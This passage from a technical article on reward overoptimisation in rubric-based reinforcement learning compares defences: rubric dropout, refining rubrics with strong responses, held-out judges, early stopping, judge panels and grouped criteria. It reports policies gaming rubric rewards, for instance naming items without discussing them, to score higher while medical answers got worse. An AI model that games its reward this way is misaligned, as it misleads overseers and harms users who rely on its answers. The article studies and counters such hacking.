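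Dropout requires no extra calls to the judge, but it mainly slows the decline. The peak score in medicine was nearly the same with dropout (31.5%) as without it (31.2%), and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropout also cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

### Telling excellent responses from good ones

Criteria that were useful at first can stop distinguishing better responses from worse ones once the policy meets most of them. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most overoptimisation.

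Their argument depends on the factor e^(reward/β) in the formula for the best possible policy under a drift penalty. This factor makes high scores count far more than low ones. Suppose the starting model's responses have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. About 63% of the trained policy's responses then come from the tenth that the reward function ranks highest, and less than 1% come from the bottom half.

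The paper's formula gives the trained policy's win rate against the starting model when the reward function puts some responses in reverse order:

| Error in the reward function | Win rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| The worse half is in reverse order | 90% |
| The better half is in reverse order | 60% |

All three policies drift equally far from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the first two win rates approach 100% and the third approaches 50%, so the benefit disappears.

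The theory explains only one kind of overoptimisation, because it assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores. Flaws like the self-praise bonus violate that assumption.

To learn to rank excellent responses, a reward model needs examples of them, and a weak policy rarely writes any. Stronger models can supply them, but a scalar reward model may learn those models' style instead of what makes the responses good. When Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar model on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, the resulting policy's win rate on medical prompts was 22.4%, compared with 26.8% when they used the policy's own responses.

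They used the strong responses to improve rubrics instead:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A judge scores a pool of strong responses with the rubric and picks the top two.
3. GPT-4.1 looks for what distinguishes these two and adds or revises criteria accordingly.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

One example concerns a girl with an infected blood clot behind the eye. Two responses gave the right diagnosis and called it an emergency, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one response had mentioned this imaging. With that and other changes, the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

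The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. The win rates compare the trained models with the official Qwen3-8B. The expert benchmarks are HealthBench for medicine and PRBench for finance.

| Training | General win rate | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.8 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuning on strong responses | 35.9 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
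| Initial rubrics | 31.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| One pair of good responses | 33.5 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| One pair of great responses | 36.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
| Four pairs of great responses | 38.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 29.6 |
| Four great pairs from 16 models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better and more varied responses produced better policies on every measure. Refining the rubrics delayed overoptimisation in longer runs but did not prevent it. Policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late in training.

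Rubric accuracy partly supports the theory. On pairs of stronger responses, accuracy rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 49.2% with four great pairs, counting ties as errors. On pairs of weaker responses, it rose less, from 66.2% to 68.9%. But using 16 models lowered accuracy on the stronger pairs to 47.9% and still gave the best policy, so accuracy on stronger responses cannot be the whole explanation.

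GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win-rate comparisons, a choice meant to avoid disagreement between the two roles. The rubrics may therefore have taught the policy GPT-4.1's preferences. The judge compared responses without the rubrics, which makes it less likely that the gains come only from longer lists of facts. The expert benchmarks are another check, though they also use rubrics.

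### Outside judges, early stopping and human audits

None of these defences guarantees a sound reward, so developers also need a measure that training does not optimise, such as scores from a held-out judge. Yang and colleagues' held-out judge cost 20 times as much per token as their training judge, so they ran it only at checkpoints.

Held-out judges can also disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared trained and untrained models' science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. A developer using only one of these judges would have confidently concluded that training made the answers better or worse, depending on the judge.

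Computing the reward with several judges makes it harder to exploit one judge's quirks. If three judges each wrongly credit 10% of unmet criteria and their errors are independent, all three wrongly credit the same unmet criterion only 0.1% of the time. If they make the same errors, the rate stays at 10%. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, weak and strong judges failed in very similar ways, so the real benefit is probably much smaller than it would be with independent errors. Running three judges of similar size also takes about three times as much compute as running one.

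Developers can use a held-out measure to decide when to stop training. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, stopping at step 240 would have kept nearly all the benefit that dropout gave. The training judge's score was still rising, so it could not have been used to identify that stopping point.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those responses become without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The signal does not measure faults the rubric omits, and each configuration had only one training run.

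Stopping early also doesn't help if the damage happens before training stops. In retrained versions of the medical policy from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

Human audits can test the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's marks with those of medical and science experts. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, about as well as human graders agree with one another. This supports the panel's marks on single criteria, but models, not people, still compared the whole responses. Clinicians reading whole answers would catch faults that no criterion covers. Their time is expensive, so they could read only a sample, and they would sometimes miss errors or disagree.

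### Do more objectives make hacking harder?

Each objective added to a reward may penalize exploits of the others, but it also gives the policy another score to exploit. In a weighted sum, points gained on one objective can offset a failure on another. Policies trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics still learned to game the reward, even though the rubrics are long.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

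They then grouped related criteria so that a group counted only if the response met all of them. Take a group with one hard criterion, which the policy meets 20% of the time, and two easy ones, which it meets 50% of the time. Assume the three are independent and have equal weight:

| Improvement | Gain with a sum | Gain if all three must hold |
|---|---|---|
| One easy criterion, from 50% to 100% | 0.167 | 0.05 |
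| The hard criterion, from 20% to 70% | 0.167 | 0.125 |

If the reward is the sum of the two criterion scores, improving either criterion raises it by the same amount, so the reward doesn't push the policy toward the harder one. If the reward requires meeting both criteria together, improving the harder one raises it two and a half times as much as improving the easier one.

| Reward for the medical policy | HealthBench rubrics | Physicians' criteria |
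|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing how the criteria were combined, but not their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. A single rating for the whole list did as well as the rewritten groups, so strict all-or-nothing scoring was not essential. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, so that a response had to meet every one to earn the reward, about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards and the policy learned nothing from them.

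All of these policies still scored far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Fine-tuning on RubricHub's example responses, without reinforcement learning, reached 66.3 and matched the best rubric reward on HealthBench. But it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while the rewritten groups did not lower it.

These experiments changed how criteria are combined but not the number of objectives, so they don't settle the general claim. They suggest that an extra objective helps only if it penalises the shortcut the policy is using and the policy can't make up the lost points elsewhere. A brevity score probably wouldn't have been enough for the medical policy, because its answers were just as poor by the physicians' criteria when they were 42% shorter.
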